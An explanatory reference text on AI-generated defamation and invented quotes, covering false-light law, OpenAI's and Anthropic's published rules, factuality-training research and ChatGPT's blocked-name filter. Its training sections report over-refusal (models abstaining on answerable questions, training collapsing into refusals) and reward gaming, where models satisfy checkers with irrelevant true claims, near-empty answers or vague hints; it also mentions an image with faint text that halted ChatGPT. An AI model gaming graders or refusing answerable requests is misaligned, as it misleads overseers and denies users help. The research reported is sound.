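Experiments on models' inner workings seem to offer a parallel to actual malice. Some models answer questions about people even when their internal activity marks the names as unfamiliar, and GPT-4 recognised most of its own false supporting claims as wrong when researchers presented them separately. A person who asserted something in either state might well be reckless.

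The parallel is useful for training but not for assigning blame. Henderson and colleagues warn that words such as "lie" wrongly suggest that AI acts consciously or with purpose. They describe its output as a product of the training data, the developers' choices and random variation. Courts in libel cases ask what a person at the company knew or doubted. An internal signal of uncertainty predicts mistakes, often imperfectly, and possibly nobody has looked at it.

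A model's uncertainty can reveal errors the company doesn't know about, and the company may know about errors in which the model is confident. Nobody at OpenAI could have known that ChatGPT would call Holmen a murderer, but the model had very little information about him, so a measure of its uncertainty might have caught the error. A model is likely to be much more confident that George Washington said "I cannot tell a lie", because so many people have repeated it, although anyone at the company who read a good biography would know the quote is false. Uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to popular falsehoods, and the company has to supply the knowledge to catch them. Likewise, if Google knew from Keene's complaints that he was not serving a life sentence, its system's confidence that he was should no longer have mattered.

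Courts require fault because publishers who had to pay for honest mistakes would also hold back true stories. Most hallucinations are honest mistakes, but a rule of conduct for models need not excuse them, because it imposes no damages. Such a rule could instead make the model refuse too much, and asking whether a statement has support addresses that risk more directly than a test of fault could.

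Cases where a user asks a model to invent something are simpler, because the request itself shows that the words are made up. The closest human comparison is Milton Shapiro, who knew that Spahn's conversations never took place because he had made them up.

### Seven cases under three standards

The table shows which content defamation, false light and a plain requirement of accuracy would each rule out, assuming that the text reaches the public and the publisher acted with whatever fault the law requires.

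| Case | Defamation | False light | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented embezzlement | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Invented religious conversion | Depends on whether a respectable part of the community would think less of the person | Violation | Violation |
| Invented heroism | No violation | Uncertain | Violation |
| Wrong birthday | No violation | No violation | Violation |
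| Faithful paraphrase in quotation marks | No violation | No violation | Violation, because the words are wrong |
| Labelled satire | No violation | No violation | No violation, if the standard covers only what the text presents as fact |
| Politician's fake quote in persuasive text | Depends on whether the quote is discreditable | Depends on whether it seriously misrepresents the politician | Violation |

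All three standards rule out ChatGPT's false claim that Mark Walters embezzled money, but they give it different weight. Plain accuracy counts it as one error, the same as a wrong birthday. A developer that trained only for accuracy might accept a few more invented crimes in exchange for many more correct dates.

False light fits the religious conversion best because it covers a serious misrepresentation of someone's beliefs whether or not anyone disapproves of them. Under a rule based on defamation, a model's conduct would depend on what the person's neighbours thought of the religion.

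The test of offence can be hard to apply when a model invents heroism. Some people would enjoy the credit for a medal they never won, but a veteran might be mortified, particularly if somebody exposed the error and readers assumed he had made the claim himself. A rule requiring accuracy forbids the invention without any guess about his feelings, and this is the right result because nobody needs a model to invent medals.

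The law is surely right not to treat a wrong birthday as an injury. The user may still want the correct date, so a model should give a date only if it has one, and say so if it is guessing. A birthday matters more when someone uses it to tell apart two people with the same name. A wrong date could then attach one man's criminal record to another man, so the model should treat the date as seriously as the record.

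False light is too lenient about paraphrases presented as quotations. Under the test in *Masson*, changing the wording of a quotation does not make it false if the meaning stays the same, and a harmless remark is unlikely to be highly offensive anyway. Many quotes that a model makes up entirely would not count as false light either, such as the bland remark about robots attributed to Reuben Binns. Sableman might have a stronger claim, because a libel lawyer could reasonably be outraged at a false quote containing a mistake about libel law. A writer might also have a stronger claim by arguing that an invented quote is like the inferior poem printed under a famous poet's name in the Institute's commentary.

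Even a bland invented quote does harm that the tort doesn't cover. Readers can no longer tell the person's words from someone else's summary, other writers copy the quote, and the speaker may have to defend a phrase they didn't choose. This was one of the reasons the *New York Times* had to correct its story about Pierre Poilievre. A model can easily prevent this harm by leaving out the quotation marks when it has a faithful paraphrase.

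For quotations, Justice White's approach suits a model better than the majority's. A model should not present words as a speaker's own if the speaker did not say them, whether or not they do any harm. The rule needs exceptions for translations, which never contain the speaker's exact words, and for the stumbles and grammatical errors that journalists have always corrected. In both cases there is an original for the reader to check.

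Labelled satire meets all three standards, but only if the accuracy standard is limited to what a text presents as fact. Taken literally, a rule that every sentence about a real person must be true would forbid the speech about bottle caps.

The fake political quote is the most troubling. An opinion piece against a tax might quote a senator who did vote for it as saying she would gladly double it. If she has taken that position elsewhere, the quote hardly misrepresents her, and false light offers her little. But voters would still judge her on a promise she never made. The harm is mostly to them, and false light does not protect readers. Labeling the quote as invented would not help the user much, because it would no longer persuade anyone. A model could still write the article using the senator's voting record, and leave a marked space for a real quote if the user can find one.

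### OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules

Both companies publish instructions for their models that are relevant to these cases. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" and incorrect doses of medicine as examples of execution errors. It said social media might amplify such information about a person. Its remedies included avoiding factual errors, expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to decide for themselves. The word "damaging" makes this example closer to defamation than to false light.

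OpenAI has updated the Spec several times since then, most recently on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the Spec's five core values. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is unsure of. Care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant professional norms.

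These two values could cover most of the seven cases. A person is clearly affected when a model misquotes them, and journalists have a professional norm of putting only a person's actual words in quotation marks. But a model has to infer from such general values that even a harmless invented quote is a false statement about what somebody said.

The Spec's chain of command also matters when a user asks for an invented quote or act. It ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and lets users override many defaults. In the 2025 version, a request to talk like a realistic pirate was enough to override the guideline against swearing. The person a text portrays has no place in this ranking, because that person gives the model no instructions. A user who asks for a cruel joke about himself can waive politeness for himself, but he can't consent to a fake confession on his boss's behalf.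 Users therefore shouldn't be able to override a rule against deceptive quotes.

Some of OpenAI's fixed commitments may already have this effect. Its 2025 red lines included a ban on using its models for manipulation or for eroding participation in civic processes, and Mowshowitz reports that these did not change in 2026. A fake quote from a candidate on the eve of an election arguably crosses them, though a fake customer quote in a review of a garage probably does not. Mowshowitz also reports that the highest-ranking rules now put more emphasis on protecting private information and obeying applicable laws. Where an invented quote is unlawful, the emphasis on obeying the law would indirectly bring defamation or false light law into the Spec.

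Anthropic addressed invented quotes more specifically in the system prompts it published for its Claude 4 models in 2025. In these standing instructions, which the model receives before a conversation starts, Anthropic told Claude to avoid persuasive writing that attributes fictional quotes to real public figures. This rule excludes the senator's promise whether or not it would offend her, so it is stricter than false light in that case. But it covers only public figures and persuasive text, and would not obviously apply to an invented interview with a private person. In the same prompts, Anthropic also told Claude to avoid creative writing about real, named public figures. That rule is much broader than false light and, taken literally, would exclude most political satire.

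Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Its honesty standards apply to sincere assertions, so a persuasive essay or role-play that a user requests does not count as a lie by Claude. An objection to a fake quote in such a text therefore has to rest on the harm it might do to others. This division seems right, because a hallucinated quote is a failure of honesty towards the user, while a requested one deceives only later readers.

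Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. With invented quotes, a model disposed to treat people fairly might detect a wrong that no rule anticipated, while a specific rule about quotation marks is easier to test. Neither approach guarantees that a model will behave as intended. In a March 2026 evaluation of how well its models follow the Spec, OpenAI found that compliance by its later GPT-5 models clustered in the mid-to-high 80s.

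### Liability law as an ethic

Some people will object to taking a rule of conduct from tort law. Courts decide when someone should have to pay, and they leave many wrongs alone because proof is difficult or because damages would deter other speakers. A model that learned only to avoid liability might refuse to discuss living people, or attach a disclaimer to everything, since disclaimers helped OpenAI defeat Walters's suit. Neither habit would make its statements more truthful. In 2025, OpenAI listed preventing serious harm and protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as separate goals, and admitted that its goals can conflict.

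The objection is sound if a developer copies the whole tort, but weaker if the developer borrows its distinctions and leaves out the parts that exist for lawsuits, such as publicity, fault and time limits. Judges have spent decades considering real people's complaints about flattering lies, altered quotes and misleading arrangements of true facts. They published their reasoning, which other judges attacked. A company writing its own policy would have trouble inventing a comparable set of hard cases.

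Scholars who apply tort law to AI disagree about how large a role it should have. Henderson and colleagues oppose both broad immunity and broad liability for AI companies. They want the law to take account of how models work and to encourage investment in specific techniques that make models more trustworthy. Their position supports using false light doctrine to guide design, because a developer can act on a distinction between kinds of falsehood more easily than on a general threat of damages.

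Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and argues that general principles of tort, contract and criminal law can govern AI without new rules made for it. Dickinson thinks legislators who regulate a new technology early tend to write down answers "before the questions have even stabilized". This argument favours borrowing from false light, because an old and general principle about misrepresenting people does not depend on how chatbots currently work. But Dickinson is defending courts, which develop the law one case at a time, and a company that turns a tort into a fixed instruction for a model is making the kind of specific rule that Dickinson distrusts.

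Unlike the law of false light, a company's instructions can change quickly. OpenAI updated the Model Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026, while the American Law Institute's definition of false light dates from 1977. But a company can also weaken a rule quickly, without hearing from the people the rule protects. That is a reason to publish the rule and the cases behind it.

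### A proposed rule

The following rule is this reference's own. It takes its scale of offence from false light and its strictness about quotations from Justice White and from German and Italian personality rights. Like data protection law, it applies regardless of audience.

> A model should state something as fact about a real person only if it has support for it. The more offensive the statement would be to a reasonable person in that person's position if it were false, the stronger the support should be. The model should report well-supported misconduct, and report accusations as accusations. It should present words as a person's own only if a source shows that the person said or wrote them, even if the words are harmless. On request, it may invent words or acts for a real person if the likely readers will recognise them as invented, but not if the text depends on readers believing them.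 When it lacks support, or cannot tell which of several people a fact concerns, it should say so.

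## Training a model to withhold unsupported claims about people

Developers have to train a model to follow a rule, because writing the rule down is not enough. They usually do this by scoring the model's answers and making the high-scoring ones more likely. If the scoring rewards guesses about people, the model will guess, even if its written instructions are sensible.

### Why guessing pays

If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that is 5% sure of someone's birthday earns an average of 0.05 points by guessing and none by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for abstaining.

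Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. A developer who compared them on accuracy alone would choose o4-mini, even though it invents more answers.

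The remedy is to charge for mistakes. In the scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t gives p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining only if the model's confidence is above t. The table shows this calculation for a model that is 80% confident.

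| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering at 80% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1 | Abstain |
| 0.99 | 99 | −19 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which seems to be a misprint.)

Kalai and colleagues want test questions to state the penalty for a wrong answer, as some school exams do. This has a limited effect on models that have not learned to use the stated penalty. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), eleven models answered 1,273 medical questions under various stated penalties and never abstained. On harder science questions, GPT-4o abstained 5% of the time with no penalty and 21% of the time with a penalty of 100. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports a similar test of four leading models from late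 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

### A higher threshold for accusations

A developer could set different confidence thresholds for different kinds of claims. If the threshold were 75% for birthdays and 99% for criminal convictions, a model that is 90% sure of both would give the birthday and withhold the conviction. No study seems to have tested separate thresholds for accusations against people.

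Some models already behave as though they had a single threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o, without any instruction about thresholds, was as likely to answer as to abstain when its confidence was about 77%. That threshold is reasonable for claims about birthdays, but with claims about criminal convictions, almost a quarter of the accusations made at that level of confidence would be false.

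Kalai and colleagues accept that some errors do more harm than others, and contrast a made-up meaning for an acronym with a wrong capacity limit for a lift. They consider it impractical to set penalties by harm, which depends on the application and the users. This is a good reason for a general test to state an arbitrary penalty, but users seldom state one when they ask about a neighbour. The list of sensitive subjects drawn from false light cases could help here, since people who label training data can apply it.

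*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a mathematical method that gives each output a severity score and limits the probability of outputs above a set score, instead of limiting all errors equally. The proposal is general and was not tested on accusations. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a related method used to train a medical model. The penalty falls mainly on errors in the most important claims, and the model can't dilute it by adding more claims.

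If a developer penalised only false accusations, the model could avoid the penalty by saying that everyone has a clean record. Telling a patient that a surgeon is licensed when the surgeon has lost that licence may do more harm than insulting the surgeon would. The developer therefore has to penalise false denials too, and to treat "I found no record of a suspension" as an abstention, not a denial. Abstentions also need careful wording, because "I don't know what Jane Doe was convicted of" implies that she was convicted of something.

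### Fine-tuning on examples of abstention

*Fine-tuning* means training a model further on a chosen set of examples. To teach abstention this way, developers collect questions that the model can't answer and give "I don't know" as the correct response.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built such a set following an earlier method called R-Tuning. They had the model answer each training question 256 times. If every answer was wrong, they replaced the correct answer in the training set with "I don't know"; otherwise, they kept it.

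Fine-tuning on correct answers alone can make hallucination worse. When Wei and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, its share of wrong answers on four sets of general questions rose from 53% to 75%, probably because it learned to give answers for which it had no basis. *FLAME* (2024) similarly found that fine-tuning a model on more accurate biographies, which a model had written with the help of retrieved documents, made it less factual. Training on the model's own writing worked better. A developer who tried to protect little-known people by adding thousands of accurate profiles of them to the fine-tuning data might therefore increase the number of inventions.

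R-Tuning does reduce errors, but it also removes many correct answers. It cut the wrong answers of another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 61% to 11%, and its right answers from 23% to 10%. The loss of right answers reflects *over-refusal*, in which a model declines questions it could have answered correctly. The method also transferred badly to a set of school mathematics problems, which the training had not covered. The model got 83% of them right before any fine-tuning, but after R-Tuning it abstained 91% of the time and got 2% right. It had apparently learned to abstain without learning when to do so. A model like that would protect people from false accusations, but it would be useless to someone checking a real accusation.

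### Preference training on fact-checked biographies

In preference training, a model learns from pairs of responses in which one is labelled as better. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues applied this to biographies in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), using a method they called FactTune. They chose 355 well-known people, 296 for training and 59 for testing, and had a small Llama model write ten short biographies of each.

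GPT-3.5 split every biography into single claims, such as that Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951. Another model compared each claim with the person's Wikipedia article, and the biography's score was the share of its claims that the article supported. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, and in each pair the biography with the higher score counted as better. The researchers then used *direct preference optimization*, which makes the better text in each pair more probable relative to the worse one while keeping the model close to its starting point.

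The trained version of Llama 2 made an average of 2.0 false claims per biography, against 6.4 for Meta's own chatbot version. It made only slightly fewer true claims, 17.1 against 19.0, so its proportion of false claims was 58% lower. People who checked an older Llama model against Wikipedia also found an improvement, from 58% of facts correct to 85%, so the gains were not just an artifact of the automatic checker.

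Tian and colleagues also tried a version that needs no Wikipedia article. It turns each claim into a question, has a model answer it 20 times and uses the share of the most common answer as the score. This reduced errors almost as much, but the biographies contained fewer true claims. The method could in principle score claims about people with no article, but it rewards consistency instead of truth, so a model that always attributed the apocryphal quote "I cannot tell a lie" to George Washington would get the highest score.

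These models are obsolete, and the experiment left out the people who most need protection, because everyone in it was well known and had a Wikipedia page. It also counted every claim equally, so a biography with one invented crime among twenty claims would have scored better than one with two wrong dates.

The improvement may not extend beyond biographies. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) applied several kinds of preference training to Llama 3 8B, using biographies. Nearly all of them improved its biographies, but nearly all did poorly on other kinds of question, including questions with false premises. A model could learn to write a careful biography of Jane Doe and still invent an offence when someone asks what she was convicted of.

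*Factuality on Demand* (2026), a more recent experiment on biographies, lets the user choose how cautious the model is. It fine-tuned a model on synthetic examples for 500 subjects, each written to a stated level of accuracy, so that the model could aim for the percentage requested in the prompt. One percentage for a whole biography is crude because a text that is 95% accurate can have all its errors in the paragraph about a criminal record. Separate levels for sensitive and harmless claims would be more useful.

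A training set specific to accusations might not need to be very large. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), a model trained on a quarter of the preference data scored only about 5% lower on factuality than one trained on all of it.

### Reinforcement learning that rewards abstention

In *reinforcement learning*, a model answers the same question several times, a program gives each answer a score called a *reward*, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. If the reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, an invention and "I don't know" both get −1, so training does not favor abstaining over inventing.

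TruthRL changes the reward for abstaining to 0. Abstaining now scores higher than inventing an answer, but a right answer still scores higher than both, so training also encourages the model to answer when it can. This is the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues with t set at 0.5.

Trained this way, Llama 3.1 8B gave wrong answers to 21% of the general questions instead of 53%, while its right answers fell only from 32% to 31%. The reward that treats abstentions as errors raised right answers to 37%, but the model almost stopped abstaining, so nearly all the rest were wrong. TruthRL also transferred much better than R-Tuning. On the mathematics problems, the model abstained 3% of the time and got 85% right.

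Wei and colleagues also tried three rewards for abstaining in a version of the model that used retrieved documents. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining a, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above (1 + a)/2. Each of the three rewards therefore corresponds to a different confidence threshold.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
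|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They prefer the middle setting, which has the largest surplus of right answers over wrong ones. That measure counts a wrong answer as heavily as a right one. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the strictest setting scores best, averaging about 3 points per 100 questions against −2 for the middle one. The strictest setting is clearly better for accusations, but still far from good enough. About 24% of the model's answers at that setting were wrong, although a threshold of 0.99 is supposed to keep that share to 1% or less. Larger models would presumably do better.

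High thresholds are also harder to train. Early in training, most of a model's answers to hard questions are wrong, so abstaining every time is the safest policy, but a model that always abstains produces no right answers to learn from. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with KnowRL, a method that gives +2 for a right answer, +1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Training collapsed into refusals whenever the researchers used the published learning rate or skipped a preliminary round of fine-tuning.

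Recent work tries to keep abstention without this collapse. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining can cut wrong answers substantially without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *CalibraRL* (2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining to how often the model's other attempts at the same question succeed, treating abstention as sensible if most are wrong and as a missed chance to answer if most are right. Even so, *KARL* (2026) describes over-refusal as a persistent problem for methods that train abstention explicitly. These papers appear to have used general or specialist questions, and none singled out questions about people.

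### Long answers that satisfy the checker

A biography can mix true and false claims, so it needs a more complicated reward than an answer that is simply right, wrong or an abstention. According to *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a language model that grades a long text may also hallucinate, and programs that look up every claim are too slow to score the many answers that reinforcement learning requires. A reward for accuracy alone also favours very short answers, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes adding terms for detail and relevance to counter this.

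Amatya and colleagues compared five methods, including those from *FLAME* and *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, on one model, Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the resulting models on 490 biographies, among other tasks, and checked each claim against web search results. The search results supported about 35% of the untrained model's claims, and no method clearly improved on that.

One method, FAITH, seemed to do slightly better at 37%, but only because it had reduced biographies to a word or a sentence, with fewer than one claim on average. With the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a model could instead raise its score by adding true claims that had little to do with the question, such as that Harvard is in Massachusetts, and 36% of that method's biographies contained such claims. Training with this method also made the model guess more on SimpleQA. It declined 41% of the questions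 instead of 81%, and the share of its attempted answers that were right fell from 18% to 9%.

The comparison is limited because Amatya and colleagues trained smaller parts of the model for less time than the original researchers did, and did not test FactTune or TruthRL. The comparison is still a good reason to distrust a factuality score that a developer reports without the number of claims and the abstention rate.

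Vague answers could be a worse problem for the people concerned. The checker in this study extracts only claims it can verify. A sentence such as "She has attracted controversy over the years" may contain none, so a model could learn to replace a specific accusation with a hint. The hint might escape any penalty and still leave readers with a false and offensive impression. A better grader would also check whether evidence supports what a reader would conclude about the person.

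### People the checker cannot find

These automatic checkers give a true claim the same label as a false one if they find no support for it. Two of the researchers in Amatya's study reviewed 300 claims by hand. Among the claims on which they agreed, the checker had correctly labeled 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The labels also depended on the source of the evidence, since Wikipedia articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web searches had supported.

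If the checker misses evidence for true claims about a senator, it adds some noise to the training. For a local electrician with no Wikipedia article and few search results, the checker may reject nearly everything, and the model would learn to withhold true claims along with false ones. That is better than inventing a conviction, but it is still over-refusal if the model has good support that the checker missed.

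*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching during training. It prepares a checklist of facts that the base model has already generated correctly and rewards the trained model for covering them truthfully, so the reward fits what the model can support. But someone still has to verify the facts beforehand, which is hardest when they concern obscure people.

Developers could get around the problem by writing complete files on imaginary people. One file might contain a conviction, another a charge that prosecutors dropped and a third neither, and the model would answer the same questions about each. The checker would then have every fact about each person, and no false answer would be about a real person. This should work for questions about documents, but it may work less well when the model has no document, because models already decline to answer more readily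 about made-up subjects than about real but obscure ones. The training set would therefore also need real people with short public records that a human has checked.

### Teaching the difference between fiction and assertion

A factuality reward would penalize jokes if it were applied to every request. Kalai and colleagues say that post-training should stop confident falsehoods, except in requested fiction. *FLAME* puts this kind of exception into practice by first sorting instructions into those that seek facts and those that do not. It scores accuracy only for responses to the first group, and scores the rest on how well they follow the instruction.

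Even with this separation, factuality training can harm a model's other abilities. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt *FLAME* with a much larger model and confirmed that it made biographies more accurate, but not that it preserved helpfulness. On general instructions, the trained model won 38% of comparisons with an ordinary one, whereas the original paper reported 51%.

Two groups are also too few for invented quotes. A request for an opinion piece with a fake promise from a senator does not seek facts, so *FLAME* would presumably judge the result on how well it followed the instruction, and a convincing fake would score highly. Training data could instead contain sets of similar requests about the same person that call for different responses:

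| Request | Response to reward |
|---|---|
| What has the senator said about the tax? | A quote with its source, or a statement that the model has none |
| Write a sketch in which she taxes clouds | The sketch, with the joke obvious from the text |
| Write an opinion piece quoting her promise to double the tax | The piece, with her voting record and a marked space for a real quote |
| Did she really say that line about clouds? | No, it comes from the sketch |

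The model could not succeed by refusing whenever it sees a senator's name, because the person and the subject stay the same across the requests. It would have to learn from the purpose of the text and its likely readers. The last request matters because the model's earlier fiction could otherwise become a source.

Two graders could score these responses. One would check the support for everything the text presents as fact. The other would see the finished text without the user's request and judge whether an ordinary reader would believe the quote was real. Hiding the request imitates what happens when a user copies the text and posts it elsewhere. A refusal to write the sketch should lose points too, or the training would produce a model that avoids satire. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind with real people's words. The second grader would probably misjudge some deadpan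 satire, so developers would need human readers for the difficult cases.

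## Source-checked quotes, name filters and corrections after complaints

Even a well-trained model will sometimes invent a quote or an accusation, so developers also use ordinary software to guard against this. The software can copy quotes directly from a source instead of having the model generate them, which makes the wording reliable, though the quote can still be used unfairly. It can also block a person's name, but this has worked badly. If a false claim still gets through and someone complains, the company has to correct it and keep it from recurring. There is little evidence on how long these corrections last.

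### Copying a quote by program

Suppose a user asks what Councillor Reed, an imaginary politician, thinks of the town library. A search finds the minutes of a meeting where Reed said, "Residents keep telling me that the library is a waste of money. They are wrong, and I will vote to keep it open."

A program splits the minutes into numbered sentences. The model reads them and gives the number of the sentence to quote instead of typing the quote itself. The program then copies that sentence into the answer. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, credits this design to Matt Yeung, who called it "Deterministic Quoting". *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out that a model merely connected to a database can still corrupt what it finds there.

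Alternatively, the model can type the quote itself, and a program can search the minutes for the same text. If the model typed "I will always vote to keep the library open", the program would find no match and reject the quote. The model could then try again or paraphrase Reed without quotation marks. The program should ignore spacing and treat straight and curly quotation marks as the same, or it will reject genuine quotes.

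It should be strict about everything else. *Verifiable by Design* (2024), which trains models to quote more, measures the share of a text's 25-character sequences that appear in a trusted collection. This looser measure is reasonable for training but too lenient for checking quotes. A 1,000-character quote that had lost the word "not" would still score about 97.5%, because only the 24 sequences that span the gap would fail to match.

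GopherCite, an early DeepMind system, prevented mismatches between quotes and sources as the model wrote. Once the model opened a quote, the system allowed only text that matched an unbroken passage in the source documents (*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, 2022).

Asking a second model to check quotes is less reliable than a text search. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on legal citations that pointed to the wrong page of the right case. Some of the passages GPT-5 wrongly accepted contained an exact quote, and in 92% of those, the quoted words were not on the cited page. About two thirds of all the models' wrong acceptances included a claim that the page "expressly states" or directly supports the point.

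### What an exact match misses

An exact-match program would accept "the library is a waste of money" as a quote from Reed, who said those words but holds the opposite view. Copying the whole sentence would keep "Residents keep telling me", but readers still wouldn't learn that Reed disagrees. As in *Masson*, leaving words out can change the meaning materially. A person or another model has to read the surrounding text to catch this.

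An exact match between a quote and its source does not establish who was speaking. When ChatGPT attributed Yulia Svyrydenko's phrase "balanced and fair" to President Zelensky, the words matched the article it cited. A program can copy the speaker's name along with the words from a transcript, but in a news article the name may be several paragraphs above the quote.

The source itself may be false. Sableman's invented quote appeared on a real web page, so it would pass the check if a chatbot copied it. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 761,495 citations from ten models with web search. About 29% led to blogs or social media, and 27% led to a type of source unsuitable for the subject. A developer could accept quotes only from the speaker's own writing, official transcripts and established news outlets. That would exclude most clickbait, but not the invented quotes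 that Ars Technica and Berlingske printed.

If Reed had spoken in Welsh, no English quote could match the minutes. The program could match the Welsh and display it beside a translation, but the match would not show whether the translation was accurate.

### Citation features and how well models use them

Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that works much like the numbered sentences in Reed's case. The feature divides documents into sentences, the model points to the ones it relies on, and Anthropic's software extracts the text. Developers can also divide a transcript into their own blocks, such as one for each speaker, which would keep each speaker's name with their words. The feature can't cite scanned PDFs without extractable text, which probably rules out many old records.

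Anthropic says the citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents. The guarantee covers the extracted passage but not the model's own sentence next to it, so a developer still has to check any quotes in that sentence.

In its guide to formatting citations, OpenAI tells developers they can have a model cite whole documents, blocks of text or ranges of lines. It recommends blocks for most purposes, because exact lines are harder for models to cite, and advises developers to validate citations before users see them. For web searches, OpenAI returns the title and address of each cited page and marks the part of the answer that the citation belongs to, but apparently does not identify the supporting passage on the page.

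Google's search feature also links parts of an answer to sources, according to Google Cloud. In an example from Firebase (2025), Google's platform for app developers, the first 85 characters of an answer about Spain winning Euro 2024 link to a page on Al Jazeera's website. Readers can follow these links to the sources, but the links don't verify quotes.

Most current models copy accurately when told to. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen models to answer 222 medical questions from four clinical guidelines and support every claim with an exact quote. Eleven supplied a matching quote for at least 90% of their claims, but 31% of the quotes from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the smaller models, did not match.

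Instructions affect how accurately models quote. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) asked models to draw on parents' words but did not tell them to copy exactly. Only 15 of GPT-5.4's 32 quotes matched the interviews, compared with 38 of 40 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The test was small and the interviews were synthetic, but a teacher who relied on GPT-5.4's version would have misquoted parents about their children.

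A genuine quote may still not support the claim beside it. In the medical test, 98% of Claude Opus 5's claims came with a matching quote, but the quotes fully supported only 37% of the claims. GPT-5-mini did best, with 78% of its claims fully supported. Opus 5 once wrote that a patient should hear about taking aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quote it gave only recommended the aspirin and did not mention when to start. Much of the missing evidence was in text the model had already read. In an answer about a person, a model could make the same mistake by using a genuine quote about a fraud charge to support a claim that the person was convicted.

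Systems that only copy text from their sources give users reliable quotes but less information. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions about research papers entirely in copied passages. Their best program for selecting passages found 45% of the words that human readers had marked as relevant, and about a third of what it selected was irrelevant. A system that quoted people this way would not invent anything, but it might omit the sentence in which Reed disagrees.

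### ChatGPT's blocked names

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT ended the conversation with an error message instead of writing the name "David Mayer". They soon found that "Brian Hood", "Jonathan Turley", "Jonathan Zittrain", "David Faber" and "Guido Scorza" had the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes this to a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before it reached the user. According to 404 Media, asking about one of the names was enough to trigger the error.

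Several of the blocked names belong to people who had complained. Turley, a law professor, had written that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment accusation and a Washington Post article to support it. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about how to make OpenAI delete personal data, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* infers that OpenAI blocked his name in response to his request. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue in 2023, and Techdirt reports that a reader noticed the block on his name about a month later. But Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, never asked for a block, and ChatGPT could still write about Mark Walters, who was suing OpenAI at the time.

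OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and it removed the block in early December. It would not discuss the other names. A spokesman told The New York Times that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy (*Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?*, 2024).

The filter applied to everyone named David Mayer. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a student of that name. One David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023, had faced frozen payments and disrupted travel for years because a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had used his name as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether the block was related to his case.

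The filter also hid true information. It stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false claim that Hood had been imprisoned for bribery, but it kept users from learning that he had exposed the bribery. Turley objected to being falsely accused and then "effectively erased".

Other people could exploit the filter too. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that the name "David Mayer" in faint lettering inside an image could stop a conversation without the user understanding why. A website's owner might also have kept ChatGPT from reading a page by adding a blocked name to it.

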